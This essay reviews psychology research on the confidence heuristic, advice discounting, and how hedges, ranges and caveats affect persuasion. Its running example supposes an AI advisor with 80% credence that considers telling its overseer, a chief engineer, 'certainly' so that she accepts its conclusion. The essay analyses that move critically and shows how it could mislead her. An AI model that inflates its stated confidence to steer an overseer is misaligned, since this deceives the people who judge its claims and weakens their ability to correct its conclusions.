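# The confidence heuristic and whether an honest AI advisor may drop its hedges

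## What is the confidence heuristic, and what counts as a hedge?

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to treat an advisor's expressed confidence as evidence of knowledge or accuracy. For example, a patient who hears two opinions about a sore knee might follow the doctor who sounds more confident. This rule of thumb is quick and often useful, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer. It matters most when people must rely on claims they cannot check. Psychologists have studied it mainly with human advisors, such as eyewitnesses, financial advisors and members of a group making a joint decision. It is now relevant to AI systems too, because the people who use and supervise them must decide how much to believe them.

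An AI system that advises a water company on maintenance assigns a probability of 80% to a conclusion most engineers would find odd, that servicing the pumps less often would reduce breakdowns. Its overseer (the person or system that judges an AI system's claims or work and decides whether to accept them) is the company's chief engineer. The system predicts that she will reject the conclusion if it answers "80%" and accept it if it answers "certainly". Its purpose may be entirely good, since it believes the conclusion and aims to reduce breakdowns. Whether an honest system may then answer "certainly" is a hard question, and it is harder because people use "confidence" to mean several different things.

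### Credence, confidence and calibration

A credence is the probability that an advisor actually assigns to a claim. The idea belongs to Bayesianism, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and judges how rational they are by whether they follow certain rules (Metcalf, 2022, *Bayesianism*). For example, someone about to draw a card from a shuffled pack should have a credence of one quarter that it will be a heart. The AI system's credence in its conclusion about the pumps is 80%.

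Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that an advisor's words or numbers convey. It may differ from the advisor's credence. In the pump case, the answer "certainly" would convey a confidence about twenty points higher than the advisor's credence.

A confident manner is fluent, unhesitating delivery, which can accompany a claim stated at any probability. A forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain without hesitating. Researchers have not always separated manner from expressed confidence. Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, trace much of the early work to the anthropologist William O'Barr, who examined more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that low-status speakers used more filler words, hesitations and phrases such as "I think". Later experimenters often varied all of these at once, so their results cannot show whether listeners rated the speaker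 lower for hesitant delivery or for stated doubt.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. An advisor is well calibrated at 80% if about 80 of every 100 claims it gives that probability turn out true. A single claim can hardly test this, because 80% may have been the right number even if the claim proves false. Some researchers use the word more loosely, for example to describe a witness who is confident about the details she gets right and unsure about those she gets wrong.

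### Hedges and caveats

Oba and Berger adopt the linguist George Lakoff's account of hedges as words or phrases that express ambiguity, caution or indecisiveness about a statement. For example, a salesman hedges when he says that a product "might be the best option" instead of saying that it "is". Numbers and ranges can also express uncertainty, so a hedge is any word, number or range that signals less than full certainty in a claim, such as "probably" or "80%".

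Oba and Berger distinguish hedges by the likelihood they suggest and by whose view they present. They cite CIA guidance on language in which "almost certainly" means around 90% and "likely" means about 75%. A repairer who tells a customer "it seems to me like the problem is the battery", rather than "it seems like the problem is the battery", puts her own judgement behind the claim.

A caveat states a condition, exception or weakness that limits a claim, such as "The data cover only pumps less than ten years old." It does not by itself give a probability, and an advisor can attach one to a claim that has no hedge, as in "This will certainly work, provided the pumps are less than ten years old."

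### Four ways to sound surer

If colleagues urge an advisor to "sound more confident," the advisor could respond in at least four ways, which differ in how they affect the listener's beliefs.

The bluntest way to sound more confident is to state a higher probability than one holds. If the AI system's credence is 80%, it does this by answering "certainly". It also does this, to a lesser degree, by answering "95%", or by answering "almost certainly" to an engineer who takes that phrase to mean 90%.

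Leaving out a caveat is different, because the stated probability may be accurate. Suppose the system answers "80%" and drops the remark about the age of the pumps. The engineer loses nothing if the company owns only new pumps, but if half of them are thirty years old, she will apply the 80% to machines that the analysis didn't cover. The omission then has much the same effect as an overstatement, even though the system reported its actual estimate.

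An advisor can also choose a vaguer hedge. "Servicing less often will probably help" is true at a credence of 80%, but it would also be true at 60% or 95%, so the engineer has to guess the figure. An advisor who expects her to guess too high may choose the word for that reason, which comes close to overstatement.

Finally, an advisor can speak firmly while stating the true probability: "The chance that this reduces breakdowns is 80%. I recommend that you do it." The advisor's expressed confidence matches its credence, without apology or throat-clearing. The firm recommendation need not mislead either. If the change is cheap and easy to reverse, an 80% chance of success may make it clearly worth trying, and the advisor can be nearly certain of that while remaining unsure whether the change will reduce breakdowns.

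### How experimenters measure influence

Psychologists mostly use the judge-advisor experiment to test whether any of this influences people. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. Wang and Du (2018) ran a typical version in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* Their participants looked at photographs of a glass filled with coins and estimated the number of coins in each. They then saw the same photographs next to their first estimates and an advisor's figure, and estimated again.

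The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first guesses 200 coins, the advisor says 300, and the judge settles on 224. The weight of advice is (224 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200) = 0.24. A judge who stays at 200 scores 0, and one who moves to 300 scores 1. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and Wang and Du treated those trials as missing. Judges sometimes move away from the advice or overshoot it, which puts the score below 0 or above 1. A final estimate of 190, for example, would give −0.1. Wang and Du followed common practice and recorded such scores as 0 or 1, whichever was nearer.

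The figure of 0.24 was the average in Wang and Du's first study, which had 50 participants. People commonly give advice much less weight than their own first guess, a pattern known as advice discounting. Across three studies, Wang and Du found that judges adjusted their estimates less when they were more confident in them, and more when they trusted the advice more.

The weight of advice measures only influence. If the glass in the example held 250 coins, the judge who ignored the advice and the judge who adopted it fully would both be wrong by 50, while moving halfway toward the advice would have given the right answer. An advisor who raises the weight therefore does not necessarily help anyone.

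The formula also shows how a change of wording could change the chief engineer's decision. Suppose she starts with a credence of 10% in the odd conclusion, gives the system's advice a weight of 0.5, and accepts anything she ends up thinking more likely than not. If the system says "80%", she moves half of the seventy points between her view and the system's, arrives at 45%, and rejects the conclusion. If it says "certainly", which she hears as 100%, she moves half of ninety points, arrives at 55%, and accepts it. The weight is the same in both cases, so she accepts the bolder answer only because it is further from her starting view. If she also uses the confidence heuristic, she will give the bolder answer more weight as well. But overstatement doesn't always lead to acceptance, even in this formula, since with a weight as low as 0.24 she would end at about 27% or 32% and reject the conclusion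 either way.

### Why following confidence can be reasonable

J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen introduced the term "confidence heuristic" in *The confidence heuristic* (1995), a theoretical paper that used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, to show that following confidence can lead two people to the best joint decision. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone used the same name for the listener's half of the idea, the tendency to trust a confident speaker. They found that college students tended to prefer an overconfident financial advisor to a reasonably well calibrated one.

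*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the 1995 account with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found one of them much better. Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends would enjoy the better restaurant more, and both would rather eat at the worse one than fail to agree and go hungry. Ava will probably argue for her choice more confidently than Ben does for his, and Ben does well to give way, even if she never mentions her sister.

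The model covers situations like this one, in which the parties want the same outcome but one is better informed. Wesson (2005), in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, stresses that Thomas and McFadyen had in mind cases where people cannot share their evidence directly and the listener cannot verify the argument. The listener then has to judge the quality of the evidence by how the speaker argues. For example, it is hard to explain why one face resembles a sketch more than another. Where reasons are easy to state, a good argument can win without much confidence behind it.

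The confidence heuristic assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find a message more persuasive the more confidently the speaker puts it. Thomas and McFadyen regarded matching confidence to information as a social norm, though Pulford and colleagues allow that it may be automatic or even instinctive.

Both parties gain from the arrangement, as a simple calculation shows. Pulford and colleagues had pairs of participants decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. Each partner earned 40p if both chose the right shape, 20p if both chose the wrong one, and nothing if they chose differently. Suppose Ava's evidence makes shape A 90% likely to be right, while Ben's makes shape B 60% likely. Suppose also that their evidence is independent and that neither shape was the favourite beforehand. The odds for A are 9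 to 1 on Ava's evidence and 4 to 6 on Ben's. Multiplying them gives 36 to 6, or a probability of about 86%. If Ava and Ben agree on A, each can expect about 37p. If they agree on B, each can expect about 23p, and if each follows their own evidence, they get nothing. Under these assumptions, the pooled odds always favour the choice of whoever has the stronger evidence, so Ben can find the best answer by comparing Ava's confidence with his own, without seeing her evidence.

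Suppose Ben now says he is 95% sure of B. He has no selfish motive, because his payoff is the same as Ava's, and his own evidence does favour B. Ava gives way, and each of them can expect about 14p less because Ben overstated his confidence without knowing what she knew.

The account therefore needs two conditions, the first of which is that the speaker and listener share interests. A used-car dealer may confidently promise that a car is good for five more years, but the buyer will sensibly discount that confidence, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or not the promise is true. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, tested what happens when interests are not shared. They gave 55 pairs a game in which the better-informed player could profit by misleading the other, and on a substantial minority of trials that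 player tried to.

The second condition is that confidence tracks evidence. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* offers some support from simple laboratory tasks, reporting that people's confidence in perceptual judgements reflected the probability that they were correct, at least in the more standard experimental designs. Wesson, however, notes a large body of research in which people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. Even so, if Ava and Ben exaggerate to about the same degree, the one with the better evidence will still sound surer. The comparison becomes unreliable when only one of them exaggerates. Wesson adds that a speaker who knows of the norm can exploit it to appear knowledgeable for a while, but risks losing their reputation once others notice.

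Unlike the car dealer, the AI system with the odd conclusion about pumps has the same goal as the chief engineer, so its position is closer to Ben's. She gives the conclusion a 10% probability, which amounts to 90% confidence that it is false. If that confidence rests on experience that the system's analysis left out, the same arithmetic puts the pooled probability of the conclusion at about 31%. She would then be right to reject it on hearing "80%", and the answer "certainly" would lead her to reverse a correct decision. If the system's 80% already accounts for everything she knows, she should move all the way to 80%, and rejecting the conclusion would be a mistake. She can't tell from the word "certainly" which situation she is in.

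## How strong is the evidence that confident advisors win out over calibrated ones?

Some of the evidence comes from correlational studies, in which researchers recorded how confident advisors were and how far people followed them. Pulford and colleagues cite one such study, on questions with demonstrably correct answers, in which an advisor's confidence was the only one of five factors that predicted whether people used the advice. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) summarises a 2001 study of trust by Sniezek and Van Swol, in which people who trusted their advisor more were more likely to take the advice and more confident after using it.

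Correlations like these can't show that confidence itself persuades people. Advisors who know more usually have more reason to be confident, and they may also argue better or answer faster. To isolate the effect of confidence, an experimenter has to keep the advisors' knowledge equal and vary only how sure they sound.

### Two advisors with the same record

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone asked college students to choose between two fictional financial advisors who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the tradeoff between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, give 75% and 95% as examples of the two levels of confidence. According to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident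 financial advisors* (2001), there were 24 stocks, and both advisors were right about the same number of them. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor.

Suppose each advisor was right about 18 of the 24 stocks. An advisor who said "75%" every time would have been calibrated, because 75% of 24 is 18. An advisor who said "95%" every time would have been overconfident, because 95% of 24 is about 23, five more than the advisor got right. A client who only counted correct calls would rate the two equally, and would have to compare the stated probabilities with the results to see the difference.

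In two of their three experiments, Price and Stone showed that an advisor's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought he was. In the third, they showed that it also affected how many correct calls the students thought he had made. This last result is the most worrying, because a track record ought to correct a false impression of expertise, and here confidence distorted the students' impression of the record.

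However, the two-thirds majority means that confidence changed the choice of only about one student in six, since about half would have picked each advisor if it had made no difference. Choosing the overconfident advisor was not necessarily harmful, either. A client who only wants to know whether to buy a stock does equally well with either advisor. The overconfident one does harm when the client uses the probability to decide how much to invest, and invests savings when told "95%" that she would have held back if told "75%".

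### Partners with unequal evidence

Pulford and colleagues instead gave people unequal evidence and let their confidence vary naturally. In their first experiment, 56 undergraduates worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each partner had a composite picture like those police make from a witness's description. One partner's picture closely resembled one of the photographs, while the other's resembled none of them strongly. The partners could talk for up to two minutes but could not see each other's picture. They knew that some pictures were better likenesses than others, but nobody told them who had the better one. After each decision, they rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that they had chosen correctly.

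Participants' ratings averaged about 70 with the good picture and 57 with the poor one. The better-informed partner prevailed on 61% of trials and the worse-informed partner on 32%. On the remaining 7%, they chose different faces. In a pilot study, people with the same poor pictures chose the right face 7% of the time when they worked alone and 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner.

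The second experiment used the shape-matching task and the shared payments described earlier. The 82 participants did not know that they and their partners saw slightly different targets, one of which made the answer much clearer. This time the better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the worse-informed one on 8%.

The 86% overstates the persuasion, because with only two shapes the partners would often have agreed by chance. The pilot results give a rough estimate of how often. People working alone chose the right shape 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence. If partners had chosen independently at those rates, both would have been right on about 48% of trials and wrong on about 4%, and they would have disagreed on the other 48%. Talking therefore removed most of the disagreements, nearly always in favour of the right answer. Each partner's average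 earnings rose from about 20p to about 36p a trial.

Pairs could use confidence to decide whom to follow, even though the partner with weak evidence was badly overconfident. In the pilot, people with weak evidence were practically guessing, yet they rated their confidence above 70%. People with strong evidence rated theirs at about 88% when they chose correctly. A listener would have been misled by taking "70%" literally, but would usually have followed the right partner by choosing the more confident one.

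Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence, however, and did not directly control how confident anyone sounded, so the better-informed partners may have won some of the arguments by giving reasons rather than by sounding confident. In the face task, participants compared ears and eyebrows, and one pointed out a possible earring. The researchers switched to shapes partly to prevent such detailed discussions. The face task transcripts also contain direct examples of the heuristic, including a pair who compared their confidence percentages and went with the higher one. Timing may also have mattered, because the first answer suggested won about two and a half times as often as it lost. In a third experiment, with 78 students, the effect was similar whether partners talked face to face or by instant message, so it does not seem to depend on voice or facial expression.

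The two sets of experiments are compatible because they differ in whether confidence was a guide to accuracy. Pulford and colleagues studied pairs in which better evidence produced more confidence, and the partners who gave way to confidence earned more money. Price and Stone gave two advisors the same number of correct calls but made one more confident, and many students still took his extra confidence as a sign that he knew more. Haran and Weisel describe the relation between confidence and accuracy as "weak to nonexistent", which is too sweeping for matching shapes but plausible for picking stocks.

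### Advisors who compete for buyers

The advisors in Price and Stone's study were hypothetical, and students risked nothing by preferring the wrong one. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up small markets in which real participants sold advice to one another. A press account of Moore's research, reposted as Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes one such market. Volunteers received cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each advisor was. Buyers preferred the confident advisors and were even willing to forgive a poor track record.

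Radzevick and Moore ran one experiment in which advisors competed for customers and another in which each advisor had a single customer. In both, the advisors were overconfident and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. In a third experiment, competition also increased overconfidence among advisors who differed in quality.

Moore argues that competition can lead advisors to exaggerate more and more. An advisor without rivals only has to seem better than no advice at all, and an honest "70%" may be enough for that. Among four sellers, the advisor who says "70%" can lose the sale to one who says "80%", who can lose the next sale to one who says "90%". How far they go should depend on how severely buyers punish mistakes, and Radzevick and Moore concluded that buyers did not punish mistakes enough.

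Buyers in these markets gained from choosing well, which addresses the complaint that earlier participants did not. But the advisors set their own confidence, so a buyer could reasonably have hoped that a confident advisor had better information. Price and Stone had ruled this out by giving both advisors the same record. Confident advisors won out in both designs, and because each design covers a gap in the other, the two results together are more credible than either alone.

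### Do advisors claim more confidence than they have?

An advisor can be overconfident without misrepresenting anything, because he may believe every number he states. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) tested whether having an audience makes advisors state more confidence.

In his first study, 216 online workers made ten predictions about whether a stock would be above or below a given price, and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that each prediction was right. Some did this privately. The others acted as advisors. Each advisor's partner saw the stated confidence and could pay a small fee to see the prediction. Each time the partner paid, the advisor earned a ticket in a raffle for $50.

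The partner was actually a computer program that Van Zant had fitted to the choices of 101 real people and adjusted so that overconfidence would not be profitable. In the first round, each additional percentage point of confidence raised the advisor's odds of selling the prediction by 5%. In later rounds, confidence did not raise the odds of the next sale after a correct prediction, and each additional point lowered them by 5% after a wrong one. Advisors who watched their sales should have become more cautious.

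The advisors did not become more cautious. They were more overconfident than the private group overall, and still were in the tenth round. People in the private group lowered their confidence after learning they had been wrong, while the advisors did not, although the evidence for this contrast was only suggestive. Van Zant concludes that advisors inflate their confidence to look competent, and keep doing so when it loses them business. However, he could not tell whether the extra overconfidence persisted among the advisors who were punished most consistently.

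Across both groups, participants were 81% confident on average but right 53% of the time. The advisors averaged about 82% confidence, which implies about 79% for the private group. People who answered privately were therefore already overconfident by more than 25 points. Having an audience added around three points, so in this study at least, most of the overconfidence was not put on for clients.

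Van Zant then ran three more experiments and surveyed professional advisors. He compared the confidence advisors expressed with their private beliefs, and found that they deliberately expressed more confidence when others would be assessing their competence and when looking competent served their own interests. Neither self-deception nor a sincere wish to help explained the increase. Their motive therefore differed from that of the AI system in the pump example, which aims only to reduce breakdowns. The advisors also overstated their confidence in a market that penalized them for it, which suggests that an advisor's belief that overstatement works is poor evidence that it does.

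Stavrova and Evans found a similar misjudgement when they asked some participants to imagine being business analysts and others to imagine being the clients who hired them. The analysts overestimated how much clients would prefer an optimistic forecast to a confident one, and were willing to use less reliable methods that produced more optimistic results. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) think there is some support for advisors' expectation that uncertainty will count against them, and agree that this expectation may lead advisors to inflate their confidence.

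### Exceptions and newer tests

Clients care about good news as well as confidence. Stavrova and Evans asked 144 people to imagine owning a small clothing business and choosing between two sales forecasts. One analyst was 80% certain of his forecast and the other 76%. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate which analyst they would rely on, where 5 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the more certain one. The average was 6.6 when the more certain analyst predicted a 5% rise in sales and the other predicted 1%. When the more certain analyst predicted the smaller rise, the average was 5.3, which was not reliably different from no preference.

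Stavrova and Evans conclude that the trade-off eliminated the preference for confidence, but it may only have offset that preference. If the effects of confidence and good news add together, the two averages imply that being four percentage points more certain was worth about one point on the scale, and the better sales forecast about two thirds of a point. The experiment does show that confidence can lose its advantage when the confident advisor gives worse news.

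The listener's way of thinking also matters. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. High scorers saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation suggested that near-certainty was possible. Someone who claims to be 95% sure of the result of an even football match, for example, may seem to them not to understand football. Palmeira and Heath found this reversal both when people evaluated one forecaster and when they chose between several.

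This is in some tension with an earlier result from Price and Stone, who found signs that students with a greater need for cognition, meaning enjoyment of hard thinking, were more drawn to the overconfident advisor. Pulford and colleagues found that need for cognition made no significant difference to who persuaded whom. Perhaps enjoying thought and checking a first impression are different traits, and only the second protects people from the heuristic. No experiment described here measured both traits in the same people, so this remains a guess.

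Palmeira and Heath also found that an advisor could seem more expert by varying her confidence more, even while lowering it on average. Suppose one advisor says "90%" about every prediction and another says "95%", "60%" and "70%" about three different ones. The second is less confident on average, but appears to distinguish what she knows well from what she doesn't. An honest advisor whose credences differ from case to case can vary her stated confidence in this way without pretence.

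In a large replication, certainty made experts slightly more persuasive. Karmarkar and Tormala had reported in 2010 that experts persuade people more by expressing uncertainty, and non-experts by expressing certainty. Løhre and colleagues repeated one of the 2010 experiments in 2024 with 1,018 participants and found no support for that pattern. According to FORRT, a project that keeps a record of replications, certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 of the typical spread between people, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.52. An effect of that size means that if one person heard the certain expert and another heard the uncertain one, the first would be more persuaded about 58% of the time. For non-experts the effect was 0.10, and the range included zero.

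### How far the results reach

Most of these participants were students or online workers, and they had little at stake. Pulford and colleagues paid an average of £7.44 for the whole face experiment, and Van Zant's advisors were competing for raffle tickets. People might examine advice more carefully if a mistake could cost them their savings, or they might defer more readily when the decision is frightening and they don't understand the subject. The experiments don't show which is more common.

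The tasks also favoured confidence over argument. Van Zant's participants knew the stocks only by letters, and it is hard to explain why a stranger looks heavy or why one shape seems closer in size to another. Pulford and colleagues chose such tasks because they expected confidence to matter most there. Pump maintenance leaves more room for argument, because the chief engineer can ask to see the breakdown records and the analysis. If she can follow them, the word "certainly" should matter less to her.

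The experiments were also short. The longest series covered 24 stocks, whereas many real advisors deal with the same clients for years. Sah, Moore and MacCoun found in 2013 that high confidence can backfire once people see that it came with low accuracy, so the advantage measured in a short experiment may not last.

The experiments also measured different kinds of success. Price and Stone asked whom students would hire, and Radzevick and Moore recorded whose advice people bought. A client can hire the most confident advisor and still ignore the advice. Of these researchers, only Pulford and colleagues observed people giving way to a partner on a particular question, and most of those who gave way had only weak evidence of their own.

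None of these experiments tested a listener like the chief engineer, who knows the subject and initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that what the advisor is telling her is true. Wang and Du found that people adjust their estimates less when they are more confident in them, which suggests that she would be harder to persuade than a student with no opinion about a fictional stock. An advisor who is certain may also seem less competent to her because she already thinks the conclusion is probably wrong. Palmeira and Heath's more reflective participants also judged highly confident advisors to be less competent.

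## Do audiences dislike uncertainty, or only certain ways of expressing it?

An advisor who says "I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win this game" expresses doubt about her own judgement. If she says "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win this game", she expresses doubt about the outcome of the game. Perhaps only the first kind of doubt makes an advisor less influential. If so, an honest advisor could report her true credence without losing influence, provided she didn't sound unsure of herself.

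### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) varied the two kinds of doubt separately. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In several of these, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Each piece of advice came from a different advisor, and all of it was good because the researchers based it on betting markets.

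Some advisors opened with "I am not sure, but", while others just gave their prediction. The prediction was either certain ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game") or uncertain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of uncertain predictions: a probability, the phrase "more likely to win", and a range for the combined score, such as 197 to 217 points. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

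Participants gave much lower ratings to advisors who said they were not sure. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length, adds that in one study, advisors who began with "I am very confident that" earned higher ratings than those who didn't. Both results fit the confidence heuristic.

Participants generally did not penalize predictions for being uncertain. They rated ranges no worse than exact figures, and they rated "a 57% chance" and "about a 57% chance" higher than a flat prediction that the team would win. "I am 57% confident that" did as well as the flat prediction. But participants rated an otherwise confident advisor's advice lower when she said that a team "will probably win" than when she said that it "will win".

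The reason for this exception is unclear. "Probably" is vague, but participants did not mind "more likely", which is also vague. People may hear "probably" as a comment on the advisor and "more likely" as a comment on the teams. The results for percentages fit this guess, since "a 57% chance", which describes the game, did better than the flat prediction, while "I am 57% confident", which describes the advisor, did only as well.

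In two further studies, participants chose between two advisors. When one gave approximate probabilities and the other made flat predictions, more than four in five participants chose the one who gave probabilities (82.4% when he was the second advisor and 83.8% when he was the first).

Flat predictions may have done badly because nobody can be certain about a baseball game. The reflective participants in Palmeira and Heath's experiments also reacted badly to high confidence, whether the topic was sport, financial advice or product performance. The preference for probabilities may be weaker when an expert could reasonably be sure.

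Participants also followed uncertain advice as often as certain advice, but picking a winner is a poor test of how much they believed it, because someone who trusts the advisor should pick the Cubs whether the advisor calls their win "certain" or gives it a 57% chance. The chief engineer starts out doubting the conclusion, so hearing "certainly" rather than "80%" can change her decision, even if she has more respect for an advisor who says "80%".

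Gaertig and Simmons's conclusion that "Advisors do not have a realistic incentive to be overconfident" is too strong. They compared probabilities with flat predictions, whereas Price and Stone compared a calibrated advisor with an overconfident one. A client can prefer "75%" to "this stock will rise" and still prefer "95%" to "75%". In the 2018 paper's laboratory study, people preferred uncertain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher, so an advisor who wanted good ratings still had a reason to inflate the number.

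### Adding a range to a best guess

Five years later, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons looked more closely at whether people act on hedged advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made numerical predictions, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw an advisor's best guess. Some saw only the guess, for example that the teams would score 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

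In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of these. In the remaining study, on baseball, the advisor's share of choices fell from 50.6% to 49.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The effects were small. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, the range raised the share from 30.4% to 33.1%. The gain was largest when people had to choose between all of their own predictions and all of the advisor's, where ranges raised the share choosing the advisor's from 10.4% to 17.5%. In a study where people predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by a given date, the range raised the weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52.

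Even when the advisor gave a range, participants usually kept their own predictions, although the advisor was more accurate in every study that used good advice. Ranges therefore only slightly reduced people's usual tendency to discount advice.

In the earlier pump example, the chief engineer gave the answer "80%" a weight of 0.5 and ended at 45%. If a well-chosen hedge raised that weight by 0.04, as the range did in the COVID-19 study, she would reach about 48% and still reject the conclusion. She would need a weight of about 0.57 to reach 50%. The comparison is rough, because a range around a forecast is not the same as a probability attached to a claim, but a gain of this size would rarely change the decision.

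The 2023 studies also didn't compare ranges with false certainty. Participants who saw no range still read that the figure was a "best prediction" or "best guess", which implies that it could be wrong. The studies show that people do not punish an advisor for adding a range to an estimate, but not that an advisor who gives a range would do better than one who claims to know the exact score.

A range can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the advisor's guesses were random numbers between 13 and 26 hits, and participants' own guesses were more accurate. Adding a range still raised the share who followed the advisor from 31.1% to 35.4%. When Gaertig and Simmons compared good and random advice in one study, they found no sign that the effect of the range depended on the quality of the advice. Showing people the advisor's past predictions and the results did not change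 the effect either. A dishonest advisor could therefore use a range, as well as a confident manner, to seem more credible than he is.

The advisor was a statistical model in ten of the studies and a person in two. The range raised the share of people who followed the advisor by about four percentage points in one of the human-advisor studies and about six in the other. In the studies with models, the change was between a one-point drop and a seven-point rise. No study compared human and statistical advisors on the same task, so it is unclear whether people welcome ranges more from one than from the other.

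### Why a range might persuade people

Giving a range may make an advisor seem more credible. In the last of the 12 studies, participants estimated how many of 100 people gave a particular survey answer, such as preferring politics to sports. They then rated the accuracy of the advisor's guess on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 5.4 for the guess alone, 5.7 with a 75% range, and 5.8 with a 95% range, although the guesses were the same. Participants' ratings of their own accuracy did not change.

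When the researchers controlled for these ratings of the advisor, the effect of the range on people's choices shrank from about six percentage points to two. This suggests that credibility explains much of the effect. However, the analysis was exploratory and correlational, so something else may have influenced both the ratings and the choices. People followed about 41% of the advice whether the range was narrower or wider. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people value a sign that an advisor has taken uncertainty into account, and that the amount of uncertainty matters less to them.

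A range also lets people check their own guess. If the advice gives a 75% chance that a total will be between 30 and 60 points, someone who expected 70 learns that her guess is probably too high, while someone who expected 50 learns that hers is plausible. A range should therefore increase reliance on the advice more among people whose guesses fall outside it, and it did. In the baseball study with random advice, the range raised the rate of following the advice from 45.8% to 58.8% among people whose guesses lay outside it, but only from 26.2% to 28.0% among those inside. In the COVID-19 study, it raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 among people outside the range and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 among those inside.

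Suppose the pumps now break down 50 times a year. The AI system could say that it expects 44 breakdowns with less servicing, with a 90% chance of between 32 and 56. If its errors follow a bell curve, that implies roughly an 80% chance of fewer than 50 breakdowns. A chief engineer who expected 65 would see that her figure is well outside the range, and might ask what the system took into account that she had not. If she expected 53, she would see that her figure is within the range, and might keep it. Both reactions would be reasonable, and she would have learned much less from the word "certainly".

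### When people expect a single answer

Most of these experiments used events whose outcomes nobody could know in advance. *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Rude, Fox and Hershfield, 2023) argues that people judge ranges differently when they think the answer is knowable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or skill, and aleatory uncertainty comes from chance.

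In one experiment, 199 participants judged people who gave a number or range for the total points in a basketball game. The answers varied in width, from exactly 203 to "200 to 205" to "140 to 260". Participants preferred narrower answers from people who had watched a finished game, but when the same answers were forecasts of a game that evening, they preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

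In another experiment, 700 participants imagined hiring a stock trader and saw a chart of a company's performance. The chart showed either absolute changes in the company's value, which the researchers expected to make the price look knowable, or relative changes, which they expected to make it look more random. Participants who saw relative changes leaned more towards candidates who had given a range. Experiments on legal settlements and weight loss had similar results, but the statistics were less clear-cut.

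This is a problem for the AI system, because its uncertainty about the pumps comes partly from a lack of knowledge. Chance will affect next year's breakdowns, but a good enough study could settle whether frequent servicing damages the pumps. The chief engineer may take "80%" as a sign that the analysis is unfinished, and she could be right.

It is less clear that choosing different words would help. In five experiments for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) tested whether people notice when an advisor's wording suits the kind of uncertainty involved. Participants paid limited attention to the match. This also weakens the guess that people dislike "probably" because it seems to describe the advisor.

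Gaertig and Simmons warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, where they may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to the forecast. An honest advisor can add a recommendation without changing the forecast's probability.

### Ranges in public statistics

Official bodies face a similar choice when they publish estimates. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text cited an official report that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some participants saw only this figure. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

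Trust in the numbers averaged 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. The drop for the sentence was about three quarters of the typical spread between people's ratings, which is large for such a slight change. The sentence also lowered trust in the report's writers a little, from 4.6 to 4.2, while the range did not. In a second experiment, the sentence again lowered trust in the number but not in the source.

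People may have good reason to trust the vaguer version less. The range shows that the estimate is probably within about 5% of the truth, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of 5% or 25%. But people did not pay close attention to the size of the uncertainty. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes made no reliable difference to how uncertain the number seemed, and only a small difference to trust.

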